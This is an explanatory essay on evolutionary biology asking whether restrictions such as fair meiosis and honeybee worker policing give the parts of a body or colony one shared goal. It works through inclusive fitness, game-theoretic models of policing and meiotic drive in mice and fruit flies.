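# Whether restricting an agent's options makes its parts share one goal

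## What it means for the parts of a system to share a goal

Genes make up genomes, cells make up bodies, and individual ants, termites, and social bees and wasps make up colonies. In each case the parts reproduce, so they can gain at one another's expense. Evolutionary biologists have long asked why they mostly do not. One answer is that rules or mechanisms restrict the parts, either by removing their opportunities to gain at the others' expense or by making those opportunities worthless. Biologists and philosophers often say that the parts work together once such a restriction holds, and some go on to treat the organism or colony as having a single goal.

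House mice carry a block of genes that illustrates the kind of behaviour a restriction might prevent. A mouse has two copies of most of its genes, one from each parent, and puts one of them into each sperm or egg. Meiosis, the cell division that does this, normally gives both copies an equal chance, which biologists call fair meiosis. The t-haplotype, a stretch of chromosome 17 inherited as a unit, breaks this rule. A male with one t-haplotype and one ordinary chromosome 17 passes the t-haplotype to between 90 and 100 per cent of his offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026), because sperm that carry it outcompete sperm that do not. Mice with two t-haplotypes die or are sterile, depending on the variant. The t-haplotype therefore spreads at the expense of the other genes in its carriers, which end up in some descendants that die or cannot reproduce.

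A honeybee worker has a similar option. She normally spends her life rearing the queen's brood, but she can activate her ovaries and lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. While the colony has a queen, other workers usually find and eat these eggs, which biologists call worker policing. In the Asian honeybee *Apis cerana*, workers' sons account for less than 1 per cent of the male brood, according to *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* (2023).

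Both cases are part of a wider puzzle. Students of animal behaviour assume that organisms act as if they were trying to maximize their reproductive success, and the assumption has worked very well. Yet genes that gain at the expense of other genes in the same body are found across the tree of life. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019) starts from this contradiction. Restrictions may explain how both things can be true, but it is less clear what a restriction changes. Taking away the worker's chance to raise sons might change what she is, in evolutionary terms, working for, or it might only remove an opportunity for conflict and leave her goal the same.

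### Fitness, relatedness and inclusive fitness

Natural selection works on differences in reproduction that genes help to cause. If mice with one version of a gene have more young on average than mice with another, and the young inherit their parents' version, it becomes more common. Biologists measure reproductive success as fitness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines as expected number of offspring. Because this number is an expected one, luck doesn't change it. If one of two identical mice drowns before it breeds, the two still had the same fitness. For a gene, the equivalent is the expected number of copies that reach the next generation.

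Animals also spread their genes through relatives, who carry many of the same ones. How much a relative counts depends on relatedness, which *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas* explains as genetic resemblance measured against two members of the population picked at random. Suppose a gene version makes up a tenth of all copies in the population, and an animal received it from its mother. A stranger has a 10 per cent chance of having received the same version from its own mother. For a full sibling, the chance is 55 per cent, because half the time the mother gave both of them the same copy, and the other half she gave the sibling her other copy, which has a 10 per cent chance of matching. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half because 55 per cent is halfway between the stranger's 10 per cent and certainty. Relatedness is 1 for clones, a quarter for half-siblings, an eighth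 for cousins and 0 for strangers.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton combined fitness and relatedness in a measure called inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction, excluding the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, plus its effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. This leads to Hamilton's rule. If an act reduces the actor's offspring by *c* and increases a relative's by *b*, selection favours it when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between them.

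The subtraction in Hamilton's definition is easy to forget, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show what goes wrong without it. Suppose a gene leads its carriers to give up two offspring so that their full siblings can rear three more. Weighted by one half, the three extra offspring count as 1.5, which is less than the two given up, so selection works against the gene. But the siblings often carry the gene too and help in return. If a carrier is also credited with the extra young it has because of their help, worth another 1.5 on average, the benefit rises to 3 and selection wrongly appears to favor the gene. This counts the same offspring twice, once for the giver of help and once for the receiver.

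The biologists Fromhage and Jennions argue that Hamilton's measure removes too much, and they propose a "folk" version that includes the help an individual receives. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's definition removes only what is peculiar to one individual's surroundings and keeps the average social environment. They add that the folk measure gives correct predictions only where two errors cancel. Wild and West have the stronger argument where goals are concerned, because a quantity that depends on what an individual's neighbours happen to do is a poor candidate for something that individual is striving to increase.

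### Speaking of genes and bees as if they had goals

This arithmetic doesn't require a gene or a bee to want anything, but biologists still talk as if they do. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins allowed himself to ask what a gene is trying to do, as long as he could always translate this back into the claim that the genes we tend to find are those whose effects increase their numbers. The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth objected thirty years later that genes don't "want" anything and that evolution is a mechanical shift in the frequencies of variants. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, accept Charlesworth's description but keep the language of wants. They allow a biologist to ask what she would do in the gene's place, provided that she then builds a mathematical model to check the answer.

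One of their examples shows why the check is needed. Females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so an X chromosome spends two-thirds of its time in females, and reasoning from goals suggests that its genes should evolve to suit females. In a population-genetic model, however, variants that benefited males spread more easily. The results differed because of an assumption about how strongly a male's single copy acts compared with a female's two. The X chromosome does have more to gain through females, but whether its genes evolve that way depends on what they are able to do. Restrictions affect a part's power to act, which is distinct from its objective. A part's objective is what selection leads it to increase, described as if the part wanted it.

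For bees, claims about goals can be translated into claims about function. A biologist might say that worker bees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) defends this as an explanation of why the behaviour evolved, but not as an account of what happens inside the insect. "The bee does not really want anything", Okasha writes, because she is responding to her hormones.

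Such shorthand can mislead even people who know that it is shorthand. Bourrat and Barron (2026) point out in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that biologists once saw workers as servants of the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. They also offer a rough test for whether something might literally have a goal, which is whether it keeps itself going and reproduces after being moved to another place in its normal surroundings. Beekeepers move hives all the time and the colonies prosper, but a gene moved elsewhere in the cell nucleus generally fails to replicate. By this test, a colony is at least a candidate for having a goal, while a gene's "objective" is a summary of what selection does to it.

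### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that the parts of a body or a colony share one goal can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The parts of a system may have the same objective. In that case, anything that raises one part's score also raises the others' scores, regardless of which options the parts have.

The parts of a system may have different objectives and still rank the available options in the same order. In a mouse where meiosis is fair, for example, selection leads each of the two versions of chromosome 17 to increase its own copies and not the other's, so their objectives differ. But neither can increase its share of the sperm, so either can leave more copies only if the mouse has more young. Gardner and Grafen's *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) describes how social partners may differ in their "ultimate objectives" while a constrained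 set of strategies brings them into "more proximate agreement for action". Agreement on action is a good name for this condition because it doesn't imply that the parties share an objective.

The claim may instead be that the body or colony as a whole behaves as if it were maximizing one thing, usually its own reproductive success. Gardner and Grafen model this idea formally, treating the group as the agent. Okasha uses the phrase "unity of purpose" for the coherence this idea requires of an organism's traits. Agreement among the parts can support such a claim, but saying that the parts agree is different from saying that the whole behaves this way.

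When a restriction fails, it becomes clear whether the parts shared an objective or only agreed on action. Parts with the same objective have no use for the options they regain, but parts that only agreed on action may come into conflict again, as the t-haplotype does wherever it escapes fair meiosis. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, conclude from a wide survey of such cases that resolutions often address how a conflict manifests but not its source.

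The absence of conflict between a system's parts is weak evidence that they share a goal. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) separates potential conflict, in which the parties' inclusive fitness peaks at different values of some trait, from actual conflict, in which they act on that difference. For example, if a colony's queen has mated with several males, some workers are full sisters and others are half-sisters. Each worker would gain by rearing new queens from among her full sisters, but no struggle follows because the workers cannot tell which larvae those are. One part's usefulness to another is also weak evidence of a shared goal. A microbe may contribute to its host's physiology without gaining any fitness by doing so, and for that reason *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* (2026) denies that the two form an individual with a common interest.

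### Shared descent and restricted options

Common descent can give parts the same objective from the start. A typical animal body begins as one fertilized egg, whose daughter cells are clones with a relatedness of 1. Suppose an option would give individual A two more offspring and individual B three fewer. If A and B are full siblings, with a relatedness of 1/2, the option changes A's inclusive fitness by 2 − 3/2 = +0.5 and B's by −3 + 2/2 = −2, so selection on A favours it and selection on B opposes it. If they are clones, each one's offspring count fully toward the other's inclusive fitness, so any option changes both by the same amount, in this case 2 − 3 = −1.

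For this reason Bourke does not call it conflict when a body has to divide its resources between survival and reproduction. Mutations aside, the same division is best for both a skin cell that will leave no descendants and a cell in the ovary. But a cell with a selfish mutation may multiply at the body's expense as a cancer, and *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) treats the potential for conflict within organisms as the norm.

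Shared descent also ensures a common goal only among the parts that share it. In a mouse with one t-haplotype, a variant of chromosome 17, the cells are clones, as in any other mouse, and all have the same objective. But the two versions of chromosome 17 inside each cell have different objectives.

Low relatedness favours policing, while high relatedness favours altruism towards kin, according to *The evolution of competition and policing* (2007), which cites data from wasps in which the groups with the lowest relatedness had the most policing. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015) nonetheless groups together the single-cell stage at the start of a life, the early setting aside of egg and sperm cells, and worker policing as traits that change the game between the parts. All three do, but in different ways. Starting from a single cell makes the parts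 clones and so gives them a common objective. Policing destroys a worker's sons without changing her relatedness to them. Setting egg and sperm cells aside early is also a restriction, because it prevents a selfish mutation that arises in the skin from reaching the next generation.

Biologists disagree about how much restrictions contributed to the history of life. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (2019) finds mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour at every level, many of them hard to detect. In a 2022 book, Jacobus Boomsma argued that such mechanisms played a minimal part in the origin of bodies and insect colonies. Bourke agrees with Boomsma about the first multicellular organisms, whose few cells were clones and so had no conflicting interests. He adds that this was possible only because earlier mechanisms had already controlled conflicts among genes, including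 those caused by genes that distort meiosis. If so, even the clearest case of shared descent depends on restricting the options of genes.

### Judging a case

A claim that a restriction has given a system one goal raises five questions, which are best answered in order because each depends on the previous answer.

1. Whose interests are in play? The answer has to name the parts and what selection leads each of them to increase. In the mouse, "the cells" and "the genes" give different results.
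2. Which options does the restriction remove? Fair meiosis stops a gene from enlarging its share of the sperm and leaves alone everything else that the gene does. Policing destroys a worker's eggs but has no bearing on how she treats the queen's.
3. Who enforces it, and what does the enforcer gain? The bees that eat eggs are parts of the colony with objectives of their own. Gardner and Grafen trace their policing to each worker's inclusive fitness, which need not coincide with the good of the colony.
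4. What conflict remains? Parts that still have different objectives may disagree over any option that the restriction has missed.
5. What may one then say of the whole? Agreement over who produces the males supports a statement about male production. To say that a colony acts as if it were maximizing one thing, a biologist needs agreement, or something close to it, across nearly everything the colony does.

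## Working out what a restriction does to each part's ranking of the options

Comparing the remaining options in pairs shows whether a restriction has made the parts agree on what to do. If, in every pair, the option that is better for the whole is also better for each part by that part's own objective, then all the parts rank the options in the same order.

Parts agree if their payoffs rank the options in the same order, even if one part gains far more than another from the same improvement. If the success of the whole is the sum of the parts' payoffs, an outcome that is better for every part is also better for the whole, because its sum is higher. Biologists sometimes measure the success of the whole in another way, such as by how many new colonies it founds. The parts could then agree on something that is bad for the whole.

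### A game with two parts

Suppose a whole has two parts, A and B, and each can either work or grab. Grabbing gets a part a larger share but reduces the total.

| What the parts do | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Payoff to each under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| A grabs, B works | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| A works, B grabs | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Both grab | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

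Without a restriction, each part does best when it grabs and the other works. Whatever B does, A gets one more by grabbing: 6 instead of 5 if B works, and 3 instead of 2 if B grabs. The same is true of B, so both grab and their total is 6 instead of the 10 they would get if both worked. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both grabbing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which neither part could do better by changing only its own.

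One remedy is to delete "grab" for both parts. *Changing the Game* (2026) does this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs and notes that the improvement comes from removing the action that kept the bad outcome in place, not from a small change in the payoffs. The parts now agree, but only trivially, because each has one option left and nothing to rank. Their agreement doesn't show what either would do if it had another choice.

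If the parts must split the total equally, each can still either work or grab. As the last column of the table shows, each part now gets 5 if both work, 4 if one grabs and 3 if both grab, so A and B rank all four outcomes alike, and in the same order as the whole. Each also does better by working, whatever the other does. Their agreement on the ranking is more informative here because it covers things they could still do.

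New options show the difference between the two remedies. Suppose "grab" is gone, but the parts discover two new ways of working together. One plan gives A 6 and B 4, perhaps because A gets the safer job, and the other gives A 4 and B 6. The total is 10 under either plan, as it is when both work in the old way. A and B rank the three possibilities in opposite orders, so they are in conflict again even though neither can grab. The conflict needn't harm the whole, but A gets 2 more from its favourite plan than from B's, so selection could favour giving up almost that much in a struggle over which plan to follow.

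An equal split prevents this conflict only if it also covers the new plans. Every plan then gives each part 5, so each part ranks the plans equally. If the split applies only to the proceeds of grabbing, the parts still disagree about the plans.

### Deleting an option, making it worthless, or leaving its benefit to chance

Restrictions in nature work in several ways, and the game helps show how their effects differ. One way is deletion, which makes an option impossible for a part to take. Many insects, for example, carry bacteria that pass to the next generation through the eggs. The bacteria compete to reach the places from which they can be passed on, and this competition can disrupt the insect's development. An insect that stops the bacteria from moving there has deleted that option.

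A restriction can also leave an option open but make it not worth taking, as when honeybee workers eat the eggs that other workers lay. In the game, suppose that any part that grabs loses 2 afterwards. A part that grabs from a worker now gets 4, less than the 5 it would get by working, and a part that grabs from a grabber gets 1, less than the 2 it would get by working. Both parts therefore work. The penalty makes them agree that the best outcome is both working and the worst is both grabbing. They still rank the other two outcomes differently, because A gets 4 if only A grabs and 2 if only B grabs, while B gets the reverse. Those two outcomes matter if a part sometimes grabs by accident or because of a mutation. A penalty smaller than 1 would not have changed either part's ranking, because grabbing would still have given it more than working.

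A restriction can also leave the benefit of an option to chance. Suppose that whenever exactly one part grabs, a coin toss decides which part gets 6 and which gets 2. Each part can then expect 4. Since fitness is an expected number, the parts rank their options as they would under an equal split. Fair meiosis is a restriction of this kind. Such a restriction works only if neither part can predict or influence the toss. If A could tell that it was going to win, it would get 6 by grabbing and would no longer do better by working.

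These differences affect how easily a restriction can evolve. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2003) compares an insect that blocks its bacteria's movements with one that randomizes which bacteria it passes on. Blocking benefits the insect immediately by reducing the disruption. Under randomization, the bacteria keep competing for many generations, until selection removes traits that no longer benefit them, and the insect gains nothing in the meantime. Frank concludes that randomization would spread only if groups of hosts competed strongly for long enough for the bacteria to evolve.

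In *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Ryan, Powers and Watson use "effective game" to mean the game that the parts play once all such factors are in place. They call a trait that changes this game a "social niche modifier". Some modifiers are restrictions, while others bring similar individuals together.

Their formula for the effect of meeting similar partners applies to the game of A and B. Suppose that a part meets a partner that behaves as it does with probability *α*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. In a population of grabbers, a rare worker gets 2 + 3*α* on average, compared with 3 for grabbing. In a population of workers, a rare grabber gets 6 − 3*α* on average, compared with 5 for working. Working is better in both populations when *α* is above one third. A grabber that meets a worker still gets 6, because *α* changes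 only how often such meetings happen. A population that has stopped grabbing may therefore not be under any restriction.

Making partners alike can even lower their total payoff. Suppose what looked like grabbing is really a different and useful job, and a pair with one part in each job gets 8 and 4 instead of 6 and 2. The total is then 12, compared with 10 when both work. Ryan, Powers and Watson note that in games of this kind a division of labour gives the best collective result, and that pairing like with like can reduce it. Deleting the second job would also reduce the total from 12 to 10. An equal split would keep it at 12, since each part would get 6 from the division of labour and both would rank it first.

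The parts may change the game themselves. In Ryan, Powers and Watson's account, a trait that makes cooperation advantageous can spread because its bearers cooperate more with one another and so leave more offspring, which inherit both the trait and the tendency to cooperate. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) models a similar process as a series of steps between games whose payoffs differ as little as possible. Such small steps may not be enough to escape a Prisoner's Dilemma, though. Ryan, Powers and Watson expect no change in behaviour there until the game has shifted far enough to make cooperation advantageous, as with the penalty smaller than 1.

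### How much a partial restriction achieves

Real restrictions are rarely complete. Frank's model of policing, which he introduced in 1995 and developed in later papers, can be used to work out what a partial one achieves. Imagine a group that lives off a shared resource. Each member grabs with some intensity *y*, and the group's average intensity is *z*, between 0 and 1. Grabbing damages the resource, so the group's success is 1 − *z*. A fraction *a* of the resource goes to the members in equal shares, whatever they do. They compete for the rest, and each gets a share in proportion to its grabbing. If policing costs nothing, a member's fitness is

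*W* = [*a* + (1 − *a*)*y*/*z*](1 − *z*).

The model also uses a measure of relatedness, *r*, which is a member's average relatedness to the whole group, including itself. In a group of four strangers, each member makes up a quarter of the group, so *r* is 0.25. In a group of four full siblings, *r* is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625. In a group of 100 strangers, it is 0.01.

To find the level of grabbing that selection favours, suppose one member grabs slightly more, by an amount *e*. The average of its group then rises by *re*, because the member is part of the group and its relatives tend to behave in the same way. This has two effects on the member's fitness. Its share of the resource grows by a proportion (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)*e*/*z*, while the group's success shrinks by a proportion *re*/(1 − *z*). Selection favours more grabbing as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so grabbing settles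 where the two are equal:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/*z* = *r*/(1 − *z*).

Solving for *z* gives

*z*\* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/[*r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)].

The group's success, 1 − *z*\*, depends heavily on both quantities.

| Fraction shared equally (*a*) | Group success at *r* = 0.25 | Group success at *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Sharing nine tenths of the resource equally triples the success of a group of four strangers, but leaves a group of 100 strangers with less than a tenth of the success it could have. Each member of the large group bears only a hundredth of the damage it does, so competing for the remaining tenth is still worthwhile. To reach a success of 0.9, the small group would have to share about 96 per cent of the resource equally, and the large group about 99.9 per cent.

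Unless the members are clones, they agree fully only when *a* = 1. Fitness is then 1 − *z*, so every member's payoff equals the group's success. At any lower value of *a*, a member of a mixed group can still gain at the others' expense, and a shortfall that looks minor may be enough to ruin a large group.

*Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion* (Frank, 2009) suggests thinking of a restriction as something that raises the correlation between members from *r* to *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. This helps describe how evenly the members share, but it is a poor guide to how well the group does. When nine tenths of the resource is shared equally (*a* = 0.9), the effective correlation is almost the same for the four strangers (0.93) as for the group of 100 (0.90), but group success is 0.77 for the four and 0.09 for the 100.

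Frank's own equations look different from the ones above because his *z* stands for competitive effort, and only a fraction 1 − *a* of that effort gets past the restriction. In his version, effort settles at (1 − *r*)/[1 − *a*(1 − *r*)]. Multiplying this by 1 − *a* gives the *z*\* above, so the two versions agree about the group's success. (The 2009 paper prints a minus sign in the fitness formula where the earlier papers have the correct plus.)

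His version also shows, as the simpler one does not, that members of a well-policed group try harder to outcompete one another than members of an unpoliced one. They do so because the effort carries no penalty and policing keeps it from doing much damage. At *r* = 0.25, as the fraction shared equally goes from 0 to 0.9 to 0.99, the grabbing that gets through falls from 0.75 to 0.23 to 0.03, while the effort behind it rises from 0.75 to 2.3 to 2.9. Frank compares the members to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings them to the surface. If the restriction suddenly failed, members putting in an effort of 2.3 would destroy the resource entirely.

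One would expect parts to behave this way if a restriction had changed what they could achieve but not their objectives. However, the result depends on effort doing no harm to the part that makes it. *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank, 1996) adds such a harm. Effort then often rises when policing first appears but falls once policing is strong, since most of the effort would be wasted. So a restriction can also make parts stop competing, if competing harms them enough.

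### Whether the parts would pay for the restriction

So far we have taken the restriction as given. In Frank's full model, the members impose it themselves through policing, and a member that invests an amount *a* in policing loses a fraction *ca* of its fitness. The question is whether policing can spread in a group that has none.

Without policing, fitness equals *r*, since grabbing settles at 1 − *r* and everyone gets an equal share. Suppose a rare mutant invests a small amount *a* in policing. Its group's average investment is *ra*, which raises the group's success from *r* to *r*[1 + *a*(1 − *r*)]. The mutant's fitness therefore rises by a proportion *a*(1 − *r*) and falls by a proportion *ca*. Policing spreads if the gain exceeds the loss, or *r* < 1 − *c*.

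This is why low relatedness favours policing in Frank's model, a result he calls surprising. When relatedness is high, members already restrain themselves, so policing adds little. When it is low, the group is doing so badly that almost any improvement is worth the sacrifice it requires. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) concludes that self-restraint among relatives is not enough for complex societies to evolve, and that enforced fairness is needed too.

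Members may be willing to give up fitness for a restriction that is still incomplete. If *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, the formula in Frank's 2009 paper gives a policing level of two thirds. Group success doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, but each member gives up a third of its fitness to policing, so its fitness rises only from 0.25 to 0.33.

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) criticise Frank's condition in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*. They point out that in his model an individual gives up a fraction of its fitness to police, so it loses less when widespread selfishness has lowered that fitness. In a group of 100 strangers without policing, fitness is 0.01, so a member that gives up half of it to police loses only 0.005. When they removed this assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. Frank also assumes that policing repairs all the damage selfishness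 does to the group, and without that assumption complete policing didn't evolve. El Mouden and colleagues also found that large groups and competition between relatives hinder policing, and that policing is easier to maintain than to establish.

Because there is no general theory, *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* models several kinds of system separately, including early replicating molecules, simple multicellular organisms, and plants and their pollinators. Enforcement evolved in all of them over a wide range of conditions, although large fitness losses from enforcing could prevent it or make it less effective. In the model of early replicators, sharing a cell gave the molecules too little common interest for much cooperation to evolve directly, but enough for selection to favour suppressing one another's selfishness. Parts may therefore evolve to restrain others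 even if they would not restrain themselves. El Mouden and colleagues give good reason to doubt that policing evolves most easily among strangers, but not to doubt that it can evolve. Their criticism also does not affect the table of group success, because the table assumes the restriction is already in place.

Policing may also bring no immediate benefit. Frank's 2003 paper has a model for this, in which the members of a group interact in two periods. During the first, cooperators can pay to expel selfish members, and whoever remains then has more cooperative company in the second. Expulsion can spread from rarity if

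*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*),

where *c* is now the cost of expelling others, *d* is the cost of cooperating and *K* is the importance of the second period relative to the first. If cooperating costs half a member's payoff, the periods matter equally and *r* is 0.25, expulsion spreads as long as *c* is below 0.5. If *r* is higher than *d*, it cannot spread at any cost, because the members already restrain themselves too much for expulsion to be worthwhile.

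Most of these calculations treat the members of a group as equally strong. Frank's 1996 paper drops that assumption, and small differences in strength then have large effects. In one example, half the members have 7.5 per cent more resources than average and the other half have 7.5 per cent less. With a policing cost of 0.1, the stronger half does all the policing. Everyone ends up with the same fitness, because the stronger members use up their whole advantage on policing.

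A more serious omission, if the question is whether the parts share a goal, is that the members of Frank's groups compete only over their shares of the resource. His models include nothing like the earlier pair of plans, where one gave A 6 and B 4 and the other gave A 4 and B 6. A value of *a* close to 1 means that a restriction has nearly ended the conflict over shares, but other conflicts need a separate check.

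### Why restrictions do not generally benefit everyone

In the game of A and B, deleting "grab" for both parts made both of them better off. Deleting it only for A forces A to work, while B still does better by grabbing, so A gets 2 and B gets 6. Without the restriction, each would get 3. The total rises from 6 to 8, so the whole benefits, but A is worse off.

Losing an option can also help the part that loses it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If someone removes the steering wheel from one car, its driver can't swerve, so the other driver has to, and the first driver wins.

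In the post *how often does taking away options help*, niplav simulated two-player games with random payoffs to find out how common each result is. The simulation found all the Nash equilibria of each game, deleted one of the first player's options, and found the equilibria again. A player counted as better off if its average payoff across the equilibria rose. The first player was usually better off in less than a third of games, while the second player was better off in about half.

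Losing an option helped a player most often when both players had many options, for example six each. It usually didn't help a player that had many options and faced an opponent with few. The opponent was more likely to gain from the player's loss of an option if the opponent had many options itself.

Random games are not a sample of the conflicts found in nature, and one commenter objected that the results probably depend heavily on which games are included. The first version also left out games in which each player has two options, such as Chicken and the game of A and B, though niplav agreed to add them. The simulation also deleted options regardless of what they did, whereas worker policing targets a particular way of gaining at others' expense. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often biological restrictions help the parts, but they do count against assuming that every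 restriction is good for everyone.

Mathematical results support the same caution. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that a player's equilibrium payoffs need not rise or fall steadily as either player gains options. Even the player that imposes a restriction may lose by it. In *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?*, Pei (2016) gives an example in which a player can remove up to a certain number of its opponent's options before the game begins, but does best by removing none.

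## Worked case: genes under fair meiosis

Like the coin toss in the game of A and B, fair meiosis leaves to chance which of two rivals gets the larger share. The parts here are the genes of one organism. Selection favors genes that leave as many copies of themselves as possible, and those copies have to pass through meiosis to reach the next generation.

### How meiosis divides a pair of chromosomes

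A chromosome is a long DNA molecule that carries many genes in a fixed order. Most animals have their chromosomes in pairs, with one of each pair from the mother and the other from the father. The two chromosomes in a pair carry the same genes at the same places, but often in different versions, called alleles. Suppose a male mouse has allele *A* on the chromosome from his mother and allele *a* at the same place on the chromosome from his father.

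His sperm should carry only one chromosome from each pair, since the egg will supply the other. Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, sets out the steps:

1. The cell copies both chromosomes, so that it has two with *A* and two with *a*.
2. The maternal and paternal chromosomes line up, break at matching points and exchange pieces. Biologists call this crossing over.
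3. The cell divides twice, which produces four cells with one chromosome each. Two carry *A* and two carry *a*.

In a male, all four cells can become sperm. In a female, only one becomes an egg.

Because of crossing over, the chromosome in a sperm is usually a mixture of the two the mouse inherited. Linked genes, which lie close together on a chromosome, mostly stay together because a break seldom falls between them. Genes on different chromosomes enter the sperm independently.

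### Why a gene under fair meiosis gains only through its organism

Okasha compares how the alleles *A* and *a* would each rank the possible outcomes for an animal that can have up to three offspring. Each allele does best if there are three offspring and all of them inherit it. *A* would even do better with two offspring, one of which inherits *A*, than with three that all inherit *a*. The animal's fitness depends only on how many offspring it has, so its ranking differs from those of both alleles.

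If meiosis is fair, an allele can affect how many offspring the animal has, but which of them inherit it is random. Two offspring are equally likely to inherit *A* and *A*, *A* and *a*, *a* and *A*, or *a* and *a*, so the expected number of copies of *A* is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1. The same is true of *a*. With *n* offspring, the expected number is *n*/2 for each allele. Both alleles therefore rank their remaining options by *n*, and so does the animal.

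Suppose that *A* improves the mouse's hearing and raises its number of offspring from 10 to 12. On average, the mouse now passes on 6 copies of *A* instead of 5, but it also passes on 6 copies of *a*, which did not contribute to the increase. *A* gains no advantage over *a* within the same mouse, but it still becomes more common in the population because mice that carry it have more young than mice that don't.

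The two alleles favour the same actions under fair meiosis but don't share an objective, since *A* would still do better if it could take *a*'s place in the sperm. Okasha points out that genes on other chromosomes rank the outcomes as the organism does whether or not meiosis is fair to *A* and *a*, because they do equally well whichever of the two gets into the sperm.

### When a distorter spreads

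A distorter gets into more than half of its carrier's offspring. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* writes the share of offspring that inherit it as (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* measures the bias. If *t* is 0, meiosis is fair, and if *t* is 1, every offspring inherits the distorter. A share of 90 per cent corresponds to a *t* of 0.8.

Distorters often harm their carriers too. Let *c* be the fraction of its offspring that a carrier loses. The table shows the results for a mouse that would have 10 offspring without this harm. It carries one copy of a distorter with a *t* of 0.5, which three quarters of its offspring inherit.

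| Number of offspring | No distorter | Distorter, *c* = 0.2 | Distorter, *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In total | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| With the distorter (or the ordinary allele in its place) | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| With the rival allele | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| With a given allele on another chromosome | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If the distorter reduces the mouse's offspring by a fraction of 0.2, from ten to eight, it gains one copy overall, while the mouse and its other genes lose. The distorter loses one copy because half of the two missing offspring would have carried it, but its bias adds two copies among the remaining eight. If the reduction is 0.4, the distorter loses too.

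In general, an ordinary allele reaches half of *n* offspring and a distorter reaches (1 + *t*)/2 of (1 − *c*)*n*. The distorter leaves more copies if (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*) > 1, which rearranges to

*c* < *t*(1 − *c*).

This is the condition for a rare distorter to spread. It can spread while reducing its carrier's offspring by up to a third if *t* is 0.5, or by up to half if *t* is 1. If two copies do no more harm than one, a distorter that meets the condition keeps spreading until it has replaced every other version of the gene. It then no longer has an advantage, but every mouse still has fewer offspring because of it.

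Okasha gives an example in which two copies of a distorter do more harm than one. Organisms without the distorter leave 10 successful sperm or eggs. Those with one copy leave 9, of which 6 carry it, and those with two copies leave 8. He calculates that the distorter would settle at a frequency of about 45 per cent, but his figures imply that it would take over completely. Paired with an ordinary allele, a distorter leaves 6 copies, while an ordinary allele would leave 5. Paired with another distorter, it leaves 4, while an ordinary allele would leave 3. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the population ends up with 8 successful sperm or eggs per organism instead of 10. The ordinary allele could persist only if organisms with two distorters left fewer than 6.

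### How three distorters disable rival sperm

The best-studied distorters in animals work in males, by disabling sperm that carry the rival chromosome. Disabling those sperm doesn't by itself put the distorter in more offspring. If a distorter killed all the rival sperm and this halved its carrier's offspring, it would be in 5 out of 5 offspring instead of 5 out of 10. In the condition above, *t* would be 1 and *c* would be 0.5, so the two sides would be equal. The distorter gains only if its own sperm fertilize some of the eggs that the dead sperm would have fertilized. This often happens, because males make far more sperm than they need.

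Segregation Distorter, or SD, is a group of linked genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Its main gene is a shortened duplicate of one that helps control traffic into and out of the cell nucleus. According to Gingell and McLean (2020), in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, the duplicate's protein ends up inside the nucleus, where it doesn't belong, and disrupts the import of other proteins. Some developing sperm then fail to replace the proteins their DNA is wound around, so they can't pack it tightly. Males with one SD chromosome pass it to almost all their offspring.

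Sperm fail if they carry a long version of Responder, a stretch of DNA in which the same short sequence repeats. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* puts the threshold at about 100 repeats, below which a chromosome is safe. Work since Okasha treats Responder as a target and holds that an SD chromosome is safe because it lacks a sensitive one, whereas Okasha had described SD as a toxin with an antidote. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, link the damage to small RNA molecules that the cell makes from Responder, but they call the mechanism elusive.

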